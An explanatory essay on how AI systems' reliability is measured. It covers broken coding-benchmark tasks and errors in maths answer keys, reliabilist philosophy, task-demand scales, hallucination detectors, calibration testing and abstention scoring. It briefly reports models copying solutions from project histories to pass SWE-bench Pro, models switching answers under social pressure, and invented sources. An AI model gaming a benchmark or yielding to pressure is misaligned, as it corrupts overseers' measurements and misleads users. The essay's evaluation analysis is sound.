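OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged it before reading the automated analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken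 overall.

Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They disagreed most about the last category, which engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Tests that are too lenient don't make a task unsolvable, so this figure may be lower partly because it covers fewer kinds of fault.

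The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks probably had tests that were too lenient, and the model may have guessed some of the missing requirements or copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

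### Errors in answer keys

Mathematics answer keys can be just as unreliable. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard problems, each reviewed by expert mathematicians. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the final figure at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

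Errors like these also distort tests of detectors. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, but the answer key marks 50 of the right answers as wrong. A perfect detector would rank all 800 right answers above all 200 wrong ones, yet its measured AUROC would be 0.90, because those 50 high-scoring answers would count as wrong.

### Is the correction circular?

If Epoch had replaced each disputed answer with a model's answer, that model's score would have risen automatically. This would have been epistemic circularity, the mistake Roxanne made when she checked whether her fuel gauge was accurate by reading the gauge. But Epoch used the AI review only to flag problems that might contain errors, which people then examined.

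How independent this examination is depends on the kind of error. In the `get_annotation` case, anyone can search the problem description for the name in the test file and see that it isn't there, without relying on the AI model that flagged the task. A disputed mathematics answer is harder to check independently, since a reviewer might accept a persuasive but faulty argument. But checking one suspicious step is usually easier than looking for an unknown error in a whole solution, which may be why the AI-assisted review found so many more errors than the earlier reviewers did.

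Disagreement with the answer key is especially informative on FrontierMath. The answers are often very large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Epoch's reviewers check that the chance of guessing one is below 1%. If two models give the same answer and it differs from the key, they are unlikely to have matched by chance. Either the key is wrong or the models made the same mistake, and working through the problem can show which.

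Choosing which cases to review can still bias the results. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was likely to miss lenient ones that let bad code pass. The hospital's pharmacists had the same problem when they re-examined only their disagreements with the detector. The SWE-bench Pro audit was better because it also looked for lenient tests, though its engineers reviewed only tasks that the automated filter had flagged. FrontierMath scores rose, as one would expect if real errors were removed, but they would also have risen if the review had examined only the models' apparent failures.

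To find errors that the models and the answer key share, Epoch would need people to solve a random sample of problems without seeing the models' answers or the key. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

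## Over which tasks is a system reliable?

Most people won't spend hours checking an answer, so they rely on the system's track record. For example, they trust a chatbot because it got 90% of the questions on some test right. But a track record covers particular tasks, and the same system can have very different records on different sets of tasks.

Suppose a system is right on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Its overall score depends on how many of each a test contains:

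90% easy, 10% hard: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

50% easy, 50% hard: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%

Both scores are accurate, but someone with a hard task should expect the system to be right 40% of the time, whichever score its maker advertises.

The mix of easy and hard tasks can also change which of two systems looks better. Suppose a second system is right on 85% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones.

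| Share of hard tasks | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| 25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that something similar happens with AI agents, and that rankings based on overall scores don't carry over to new settings. In some competitions, for example, the rankings changed between the public test and a hidden one, but Patel considers the evidence so far too thin to confirm the argument.

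### The generality problem

Philosophers met this difficulty in reliabilism, the theory that Vogel attacked with his fuel-gauge example. In process reliabilism, the version Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Believing whatever a chatbot outputs is a belief-forming process, so if the chatbot is usually right, the beliefs its users form this way are justified even if they have no idea how it works.

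Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for the dose of a rarely used drug. The answer belongs to several classes, and the chatbot might have a different success rate in each.

| Class | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 90% |
| Medical answers | 80% |
| Answers about rare drug doses | 55% |

If the nurse believes the answer, her belief could be classed as the product of a process that is right 90% of the time, or of one that is right 55% of the time. Any particular way of coming to believe something belongs to many types, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which type's success rate matters. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, known as the generality problem.

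Always choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because that class contains only this answer. Its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the nurse would need to know the correct dose to tell which. Success rates for narrow classes are also hard to measure. If a test included only 20 questions about rare drug doses and the chatbot got 11 right, its true success rate could be as low as 35% or as high as 75%.

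Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, reviews several proposals for choosing the class:

- Juan Comesaña classifies beliefs by the evidence they rest on. The nurse's evidence is that the chatbot gave this dose.
- Jönsson and Olsson use the description that people would naturally give. They would probably describe the nurse as believing what the chatbot told her.
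- Jack Lyons puts two beliefs in the same class if the person's mind went through the same steps, with the same settings, to reach them.
- James Beebe uses the broadest class that cannot be split any further by a factor that affects the success rate.

Buijsman argues that the first three proposals all lead to the broad class of chatbot answers, because the nurse treats an answer about a rare drug the same way as one about aspirin. In the example, her belief would then get credit for a 90% success rate, although the chatbot is wrong about rare doses almost half the time.

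Beebe's proposal has the opposite problem. Lyons imagines someone who multiplies whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2 and for no other pair of positive numbers. The method almost always fails for numbers up to a million, fails slightly less often for numbers up to ten, and always works for 2 × 2. Each restriction changes the success rate, so Beebe's rule keeps splitting the class until 2 × 2 is on its own. Julien Dutant and Olsson argue that, in general, the rule keeps splitting classes until each contains only true beliefs or only false ones. An answer would then count as reliable if and only if it was right, so the rule wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know the right answer.

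### Measuring over similar cases

Buijsman's own solution is to keep the broad class but measure reliability over only part of it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Over all possible inputs, practically every machine-learning system is unreliable.
2. People can nevertheless get justified beliefs from some of these systems.
3. So the reliability that matters for justification must cover a smaller range of inputs.

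The evidence for the first step comes mostly from image recognition. In one experiment, a system recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Reliability also changes over time. Programs that predicted product demand worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks.

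Buijsman argues only briefly for the second step. He points out that such systems do fairly well in practice, for instance when driving cars on motorways. Rejecting this step would mean that nobody could be justified in trusting a system that worked extremely well on every image it would ever receive, just because it would misclassify pictures of static.

He restricts the range in two ways. The inputs should be plausible variations on the actual input, and the contents should be similar. If a system reports a hammer, for example, the range should include other images in which it reports a hammer, and images of hammers that it misses. The system's success over this range must not be an accident, which usually means that its training prepared it for such cases.

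His best example is a program that guessed people's gender from photographs. It was right about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% of the time for the group it did worst on. An average over all faces would describe neither group well. Measuring reliability in "normal circumstances", which is the philosopher Peter Graham's suggestion, wouldn't help, because the faces the program got wrong were normal.

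This approach gives a sensible result for the nurse. Her question is more similar to questions about other rare drugs than to questions about French history, so the relevant figure is closer to 55% than to 90%.

But somebody has to decide what counts as similar. One measure that Buijsman cites compares two inputs feature by feature:

distance = sum over all features of (difference in the feature ÷ how much that feature typically varies)

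Suppose two loan applicants differ by 10 years in age and $2,000 in income, and that ages typically vary by 10 years and incomes by $10,000. Dividing each difference by its typical variation and adding the results gives a distance of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. This works because loan applications already consist of a few measured features, which questions to a chatbot don't. For example, two drugs with nearly identical names may have very different doses, so it isn't obvious whether a question about one is close to a question about the other.

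The range also has to be the right size. If it is too small, adding counts as a reliable way to multiply 2 by 2, but if it is too large, it includes the upside-down buses again. Buijsman acknowledges this trade-off, and says only that the choice must not depend on where the system happens to be right. He has probably identified the right kind of range, but he doesn't give a procedure for finding it.

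### Evidence that a system is reliable

Goldman's theory can count a belief as justified even if nobody has any reason to think that the process behind it is reliable, so it is little help to a hospital choosing a chatbot. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more practical version, computational reliabilism, which also asks people to give reasons for thinking that a system is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists four sources these reasons can come from: tests of the system, checks that small changes don't upset its results, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of these requires people to follow every step of the computation.

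Durán extends the idea to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. He adds two broader kinds of evidence: whether the system fits into sound scientific practice and whether it has survived debate among scientists and the public.

Durán's main example shows why test results aren't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes. The program distinguished these people from the rest with an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests the original labels matched something in the photographs, but it doesn't show that the program had detected criminality. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial features,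 however well the program sorts photographs.

Durán says the program classifies faces correctly about 95% of the time, but its AUROC of 0.954 measures ranking, not accuracy. This correction doesn't affect his point. He also doubts that the program would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, which again concerns the range of cases.

The kinds of evidence Durán describes would help the hospital. It could test the chatbot on rare drug doses, rephrase the questions, look at other hospitals' experience and ask pharmacists what they think. But the hospital has to choose a range of tasks before it can take any of these steps. If the chatbot passed every test on common drugs and had an excellent record with them, the nurse still wouldn't know whether it was reliable for the drug she was asking about. Durán accepts that the relevance of each kind of evidence depends on the context.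 People can therefore use computational reliabilism to decide what evidence to collect once they have chosen a range, but not to choose the range itself.

### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt have two other objections to computational reliabilism. The first is that it ascribes reliability to the computer alone, when a belief also depends on how the user reacts. They give the example of a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful.

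Suppose the nurse's hospital gets 1,000 answers about rare drug doses from the chatbot, and 550 are right. A patient who believes all of them will be right 55% of the time. A pharmacist rejects 360 of the 450 wrong answers but also 50 of the right ones. She accepts 590 answers, of which 500 are right, so about 85% of the beliefs she forms are true. Her beliefs are more reliable than the patient's, even though the chatbot is equally reliable for both.

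This is a good objection, and it makes the range harder to choose, since a test would have to specify the users as well as the tasks. Measuring the chatbot separately is still useful, because otherwise a hospital could not tell whether a good result was due to the chatbot or the pharmacists.

The other objection concerns how often a process must be right to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt argue that this depends on the moral stakes. A process that is right 85% of the time might be good enough for suggesting crossword answers, but not for setting doses. The stakes should affect whether people act on an answer, but it seems clearer to keep them out of the measurement. We can say that the process is right 85% of the time in both cases, and that setting doses requires a higher rate. Then people who disagree about the stakes can still agree on the figure.

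### Reliable but untrustworthy

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that even a high success rate doesn't make a system trustworthy, because trust requires safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have gone wrong. A parachute might open 99% of the time but nearly fail on every jump because of a design flaw. It would be statistically reliable, but Pritchard says nobody should trust it.

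Pritchard makes the same distinction for beliefs. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know. According to Pritchard, generative AI resembles the first case. It is generally accurate, but it easily produces false answers where people wouldn't expect them, sometimes with invented sources, because it was trained to imitate expert answers rather than to give true ones. Trusting it is therefore not a way to gain knowledge, although someone who checks its answers independently can still learn from it.

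The parachute example is less convincing than it looks. A 1% chance of death on each jump is far too high, whatever the cause. A fairer comparison is with a second parachute that also fails on 1% of jumps, but only because the factory packs one in a hundred wrongly. If nobody can tell which ones are badly packed, a skydiver seems to have no reason to prefer it to the first. In the lottery case, Pritchard is right that tearing up the ticket without reading the result would be foolish, but this may be because checking takes almost no effort and the prize is enormous.

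Some of his evidence is also weak. He treats a model's readiness to withdraw a false answer when challenged as a sign that it was indifferent to accuracy. But models also give way under other kinds of pressure, such as switching to the answer that a supposed expert preferred, so a withdrawal is weak evidence about the original answer. He also claims that tiny changes to an image can produce wildly wrong descriptions, but the 2019 study he cites tested image classifiers, not chatbots.

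Applying safety to the nurse's question also requires choosing a range of similar cases. Suppose the chatbot gives the right dose however she phrases the question. Its answer is safe if the similar cases are only other phrasings, but not if they include questions about other rare drugs, because the chatbot gets 45% of those wrong. Pritchard treats trusting generative AI as a single method, which favours a broad range, and under a broad enough range even "Paris is the capital of France" would come from an unsafe source. His argument shows that an overall success rate can't establish how easily a particular answer might have been wrong, but it doesn't show that all of a generative model's answers could have been wrong equally easily.

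### Describing tasks by their demands

All these accounts need a way to group tasks more narrowly than "chatbot answers" but more broadly than a single question. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose grouping tasks by what they demand of whoever answers. The paper first appeared as a preprint and, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, was published in *Nature* in April 2026.

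The preprint describes each question with 18 scales:

- Eleven measure demands on abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds.
- Five measure the knowledge required, in applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and everyday life.
- One measures how unusual the question is, and another how long a competent person would need to answer it.

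Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Each step up is supposed to mean, very roughly, that a tenth as many people could answer. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Rating a question doesn't require knowing whether a model's answer to it is right. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, although all five raters co-wrote the paper.

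A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest ones to the test would lower this below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the model's success rate at each level would be the same. Measuring ability this way addresses the problem of the 89.5% and 67.5% scores, provided that questions at the same level are about equally hard for the model.

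### Predicting success on new tasks

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a simple forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

For better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models:

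1. Run the model on the rated questions and mark its answers right or wrong.
2. Fit a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers.
3. Rate a new question and read off the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

They compared this with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One averages standard numerical representations of the words, and the other is a small Llama model trained for the purpose. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

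| Predictor | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Demand levels | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Average of word representations | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average of word representations | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Trained Llama model | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
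| Trained Llama model | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

Predictions from the demand levels got worse on unfamiliar material, but less so than predictions from the wording. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, points out that the demand levels' advantage over the Llama model is much clearer in calibration than in AUROC. Once the questions have ratings, fitting a predictor to them takes about 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version.

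The size of the drop differed between models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. o1 already got 84.3% of the questions right, and the leading models have improved a great deal since, so the shortage has presumably worsened.

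Part of each AUROC may also come from recognising hard kinds of question. For the system that is right on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, a predictor based only on whether a task is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.81 on the even mix and 0.76 on the 90–10 mix. Yet it would do no better than chance among the easy tasks or among the hard ones. A predictor can therefore have an AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks and still be quite poor at separating right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty.

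Several papers from 2026 build on the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to give the levels a firmer meaning by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question. If each level up means that a tenth as many people could answer, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. But the estimates rely on a language model to adjust results from the people who took the tests, so they may be wrong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand levels to predict the risk of failure before the model has answered. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the approach to jobs, and warns that available benchmarks do too little to test long-term planning, interactive use of tools and perception beyond text. Many jobs depend on these abilities, and current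 systems seem weakest at them.

### A shared vocabulary for separate forecasts

The demand scales come closer to solving the generality problem than the philosophers' proposals do. They put the nurse's question in a class with others that make similar demands, perhaps very unusual questions that need a lot of applied knowledge but little reasoning. This class is much narrower than "chatbot answers", and nobody can keep splitting it until only one answer is left, because the list of scales is fixed in advance.

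Grouping tasks by their ratings may still put them in the wrong class, because the scale for applied sciences covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and engineering together. A question about a rare drug and one about an obscure tax rule could have the same ratings on every scale. The predictor would give both the same chance of success, even if the model were good at tax law and bad at pharmacology. In *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much higher error rate on medical questions than on legal ones, which suggests that combining these fields could matter, although the two sets of questions may also have differed in their demands.

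The forecast also depends on the question and not on the model's answer. If a model names the right target for sotorasib in one run and a wrong one in another, both answers get the same probability of being correct. The scales can help someone decide whether to ask a model a question, or which model to ask, but they can't help them tell which of its answers to that question are right.

The results partly support the claim that a fixed indicator can work in new domains. Without refitting, the predictors ranked questions from unseen benchmarks better than chance, and their probabilities were off by only about 4 percentage points on average. But they predict how a particular model will do. One model is likely to answer a level-4 natural science question correctly while another is not, so the ratings alone don't determine whether an answer is reliable.

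One predictor could in principle cover many systems if it also had information about each of them. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) takes this approach with coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it use tools. It fits a predictor on three benchmarks and tests it on a fourth, but the test excludes any agent whose model or software was not in the training data. A predictor of this kind still needs past results for each agent's model and software.

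The scales are therefore best seen as common measures for forecasting how particular models will perform, not as a general criterion for reliable answers. If the nurse's hospital switches to a new chatbot, it can keep the question ratings, but someone has to run the new model on the questions and mark its answers before the hospital can forecast how it will perform.

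## How should calibration and reliability be tested?

When a hospital runs a new chatbot on a set of questions and marks the answers, the result depends heavily on choices it makes beforehand. The hospital may be testing the chatbot itself, or a detector that flags the chatbot's wrong answers. Most of the same steps apply to both:

1. State the range of tasks that the result should cover.
2. Draw a random sample of questions from that range.
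3. Have people label the answers without seeing the detector's scores.
4. Fix the detector's threshold, and the rule for judging success, before looking at the test results.
5. Leave whole domains and whole models out of the fitting, in turn, and test the detector on them.
6. Report each domain separately, with the number of answers and the share that were wrong.

The generality problem means that nothing about the chatbot determines which range of questions to test, so the hospital has to choose one. "Medical questions" is too vague to sample from, but the hospital can use its own records to sample "dosing questions that our nurses type into this chatbot while it is connected to our drug database."

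A purely random sample may contain too few of the questions that matter most. If 2% of the nurses' questions concern rare drugs, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20. The hospital could include 200 instead and give each one a tenth of the normal weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

### Labels and thresholds

The hospital has to decide what counts as correct before anyone labels an answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build detectors of false answers in Arabic. In one example, someone asks a model what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answers 1945. The year is right, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the annotators labelled the answer a hallucination.

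The competition used two collections of questions with different labelling rules. In one, annotators didn't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model expressed doubt about it. In the other, they counted any answer with a false supporting detail as a hallucination, even if its main point was right. Teams trained their detectors on both collections, so the "hallucination" label in their training data didn't always mean the same thing.

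The choice of grader can also change a test's results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether language models follow instructions about when to decline to answer. It compared two automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, and a program that looked for accepted answers and set phrases agreed 83.8% of the time. Two of the study's seven main hypothesis tests came out differently with the program as grader.

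Trying 20 thresholds on the test answers and reporting the best one makes almost any detector look better than it is. Moon guarded against this by writing down the hypotheses and tests before the main run and computing a hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Moon acknowledges that readers mostly have to take this record on trust, because only the version from just before grading has an outside timestamp.

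### New questions and new models

The Arabic competition included two tests of how well detectors generalize. One used new questions answered by the same five models as in the training data, and the other used new questions answered by new models. Teams submitted their programs for the organizers to run, so that the test answers stayed hidden.

The best AUROC was 0.772 on the first test, which had 1,030 answers, and 0.767 on the second, which had 412. The team REGLAT won the first and came second in the second, while NAMAA came third among the teams in the first and won the second. These differences are too small to take seriously, because even if the 412 answers were independent and half of them were wrong, an AUROC of 0.77 would be uncertain by about 4.5 points either way.

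REGLAT's detector had scored 0.941 on the practice data for the first test, 17 points higher than on the test itself. The new questions may have contributed to the drop, but the mix of questions also changed. The practice data combined the two collections, while the test used only the one whose creators had kept questions that consistently led models to make errors. Alansari and colleagues accept that this change partly explains the drop.

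The second test also shows why a threshold needs its own check. The team Sense ranked answers better than the team Scalar_NITK, with an AUROC of 0.720 against 0.680, but its F1, averaged over true and false answers, was only 0.483 against Scalar_NITK's 0.672. Sense had scored 0.715 on the practice data. The most likely explanation is that its threshold was wrong for the new models' answers.

The second test changed both the questions and the models, so a low score would not show which change caused it. A hospital with answers from four models in five domains has 20 combinations of model and domain. To separate the two effects, the hospital could leave out one model and one domain, fit the detector on the remaining 12 combinations, and test it on the other eight.

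| Test answers | Combinations | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, new model | 4 | The detector depends on the model |
| New domain, familiar model | 3 | The detector depends on the domain |
| New domain, new model | 1 | Either or both |

The hospital would then repeat this for each of the 20 pairings of a model and a domain. The test questions in the familiar domains must also be new, because the detector may have memorised the old ones. Probes often transferred between subjects that shared a format, so some of the domains should differ in format as well as subject.

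### The average can hide two errors

Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every answer to 500 law questions and 500 history questions.

| | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 500 | 325 | 65% | 80% | 15 points too high |
| History | 500 | 475 | 95% | 80% | 15 points too low |
| Both together | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | None |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, where one in five answers given with 80% confidence is wrong. But on a lawyer's questions, more than one in three answers given with that confidence are wrong.

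Separate figures also let a firm with a different mix of law and history questions estimate overall accuracy on its own questions, which it can't do from the pooled figure.

The hospital should also measure discrimination within each domain, because a pooled AUROC can be high even when the score only separates hard domains from easy ones.

### Calibration within groups

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, such as answers about law, answers about history and answers about medicine. The groups may overlap, so the same answer can belong to both "law" and "long answers". Detommaso and colleagues later applied multicalibration to language models, grouping questions by topic.

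Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure a group's calibration error like this:

error = sum over confidence levels of (share of the group's answers at that level) × (confidence − accuracy at that level)²

In the example, every answer has the same confidence, so the error is 0.15², or 0.0225, for both law and history. A group passes if its error is at most α divided by the group's share of all answers, where α is a tolerance chosen in advance.

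Dividing by the group's share makes the standard much weaker for small groups. If α is 0.001, a group with half of the answers can have an error of up to 0.002. When all its answers have the same confidence, this allows a gap of about 4.5 points, so law and history both fail. A group with 1% of the answers can have an error of 0.1, which allows a gap of 32 points. Questions about rare drugs might form such a group. The weaker standard is statistically reasonable because small groups provide little data, but people who ask those questions may get very little assurance from knowing that a model is "multicalibrated".

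A simple algorithm can correct a score that fails:

1. For each group and confidence level, multiply the squared gap between confidence and accuracy by the share of all answers involved.
2. Where the result is largest, replace the stated confidence with the observed accuracy.
3. Repeat until every group passes.

In the example, the algorithm changes the confidence for law to 65% and then the confidence for history to 95%. The Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.160 to 0.149 and then to 0.138.

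The result of a calibration test depends on which groups of answers are checked. Fedorova and colleagues examined answers about computer security with confidence scores between 70% and 80%, after the scores had been corrected by topic. Confidence averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the scores looked well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

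They therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Another language model sorted the answers into these groups. On four sets of questions answered by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, which suggests that mistakes in confidence depended partly on how the model had reasoned. This is encouraging for general indicators, but the answers used for fitting and testing seem to have come from the same collections of questions, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work in a new subject.

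Adding more groups can't solve the problem completely. If every possible question were its own group, a multicalibrated score would have to give each answer's true probability of being right, and nobody could collect enough labels for that. Like other guarantees, multicalibration can cover groups chosen in advance but not every individual case. It also requires labeled answers from each group, so it is a way of refitting a score to known domains.

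### How many answers does a test need?

If a is the accuracy and n is the number of independent answers, the usual approximation for the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 answers and about 2.5 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

Checking calibration takes far more answers than checking accuracy, because each confidence band needs its own sample. With 20 domains, 10 confidence bands per domain and 100 answers per band, the hospital would need 20,000 labelled answers. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to label each one, that is almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's full-time work.

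Even that figure is optimistic, because models don't spread their answers evenly across the bands. In the test of GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent, only 5 of 123 answers had a stated confidence between 60 and 89. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,500 answers to get 100 in that range.

Several models' answers to the same question also provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. In the Arabic competition, five models answered the same 206 questions, giving 1,030 answers. If the correlation between models' success on a question were 0.5, those answers would be about as informative as 343 independent ones.

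Finally, a test with 200 separate bands will produce some false alarms. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about 10 of the 200 would fall outside their 95% margins by chance.

Given these costs, there is a good case for cheaper pooled tests. If the hospital only needs to know how many corrections its staff will have to make in total, 1,000 answers drawn from its usual mix of questions are enough for a fairly precise estimate. Errors in opposite directions don't harm that estimate. A pooled test can also rule out a very inaccurate chatbot before anyone pays for a detailed test. The result becomes misleading when people apply it to a particular domain or to a different mix of questions.

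A sensible compromise would be to label 100 answers in each of the 20 domains, which takes 2,000 answers instead of 20,000, and compare average confidence with accuracy without dividing the answers into bands. In the law example, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the test would probably detect a 15-point gap. It would miss domains where the model was too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others. The hospital could then collect new answers in the domains that looked worst and those where mistakes are most dangerous.

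### Scoring "I don't know"

A test that counts only right answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model can only gain by guessing. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state a confidence target t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

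p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the target. The table shows the penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
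| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how scoring by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong over three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 240 of 1,000 questions right and 760 wrong, and another gets 220 right and 230 wrong and abstains on the rest. The first is more accurate. But with a target of 50%, a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, so the first model scores −520 and the second −10.

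They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do, which varies by use. Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the instructions state it. One model could then score best at every penalty, whereas with a hidden penalty, the best model would depend on the value chosen.

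### Abstention and proper scoring rules

Statisticians call the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule because a model does best under it by stating its true probability of being right. A single target is a much cruder test. At a target of 75%, a model that answers gets the same score whether its confidence in the answer is 76% or 99%.

Using many targets removes this difference. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper describes an equivalent version of their rule, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence c is greater than t. Let y be 1 if its answer would be right and 0 if it would be wrong. Averaged evenly over every target from 0 to 1, its score is:

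c × y + (1 − c²)/2 = (1 + y − (c − y)²)/2

The term (c − y)² is the Brier penalty, so the average rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. Moon points out that, more generally, proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like these.

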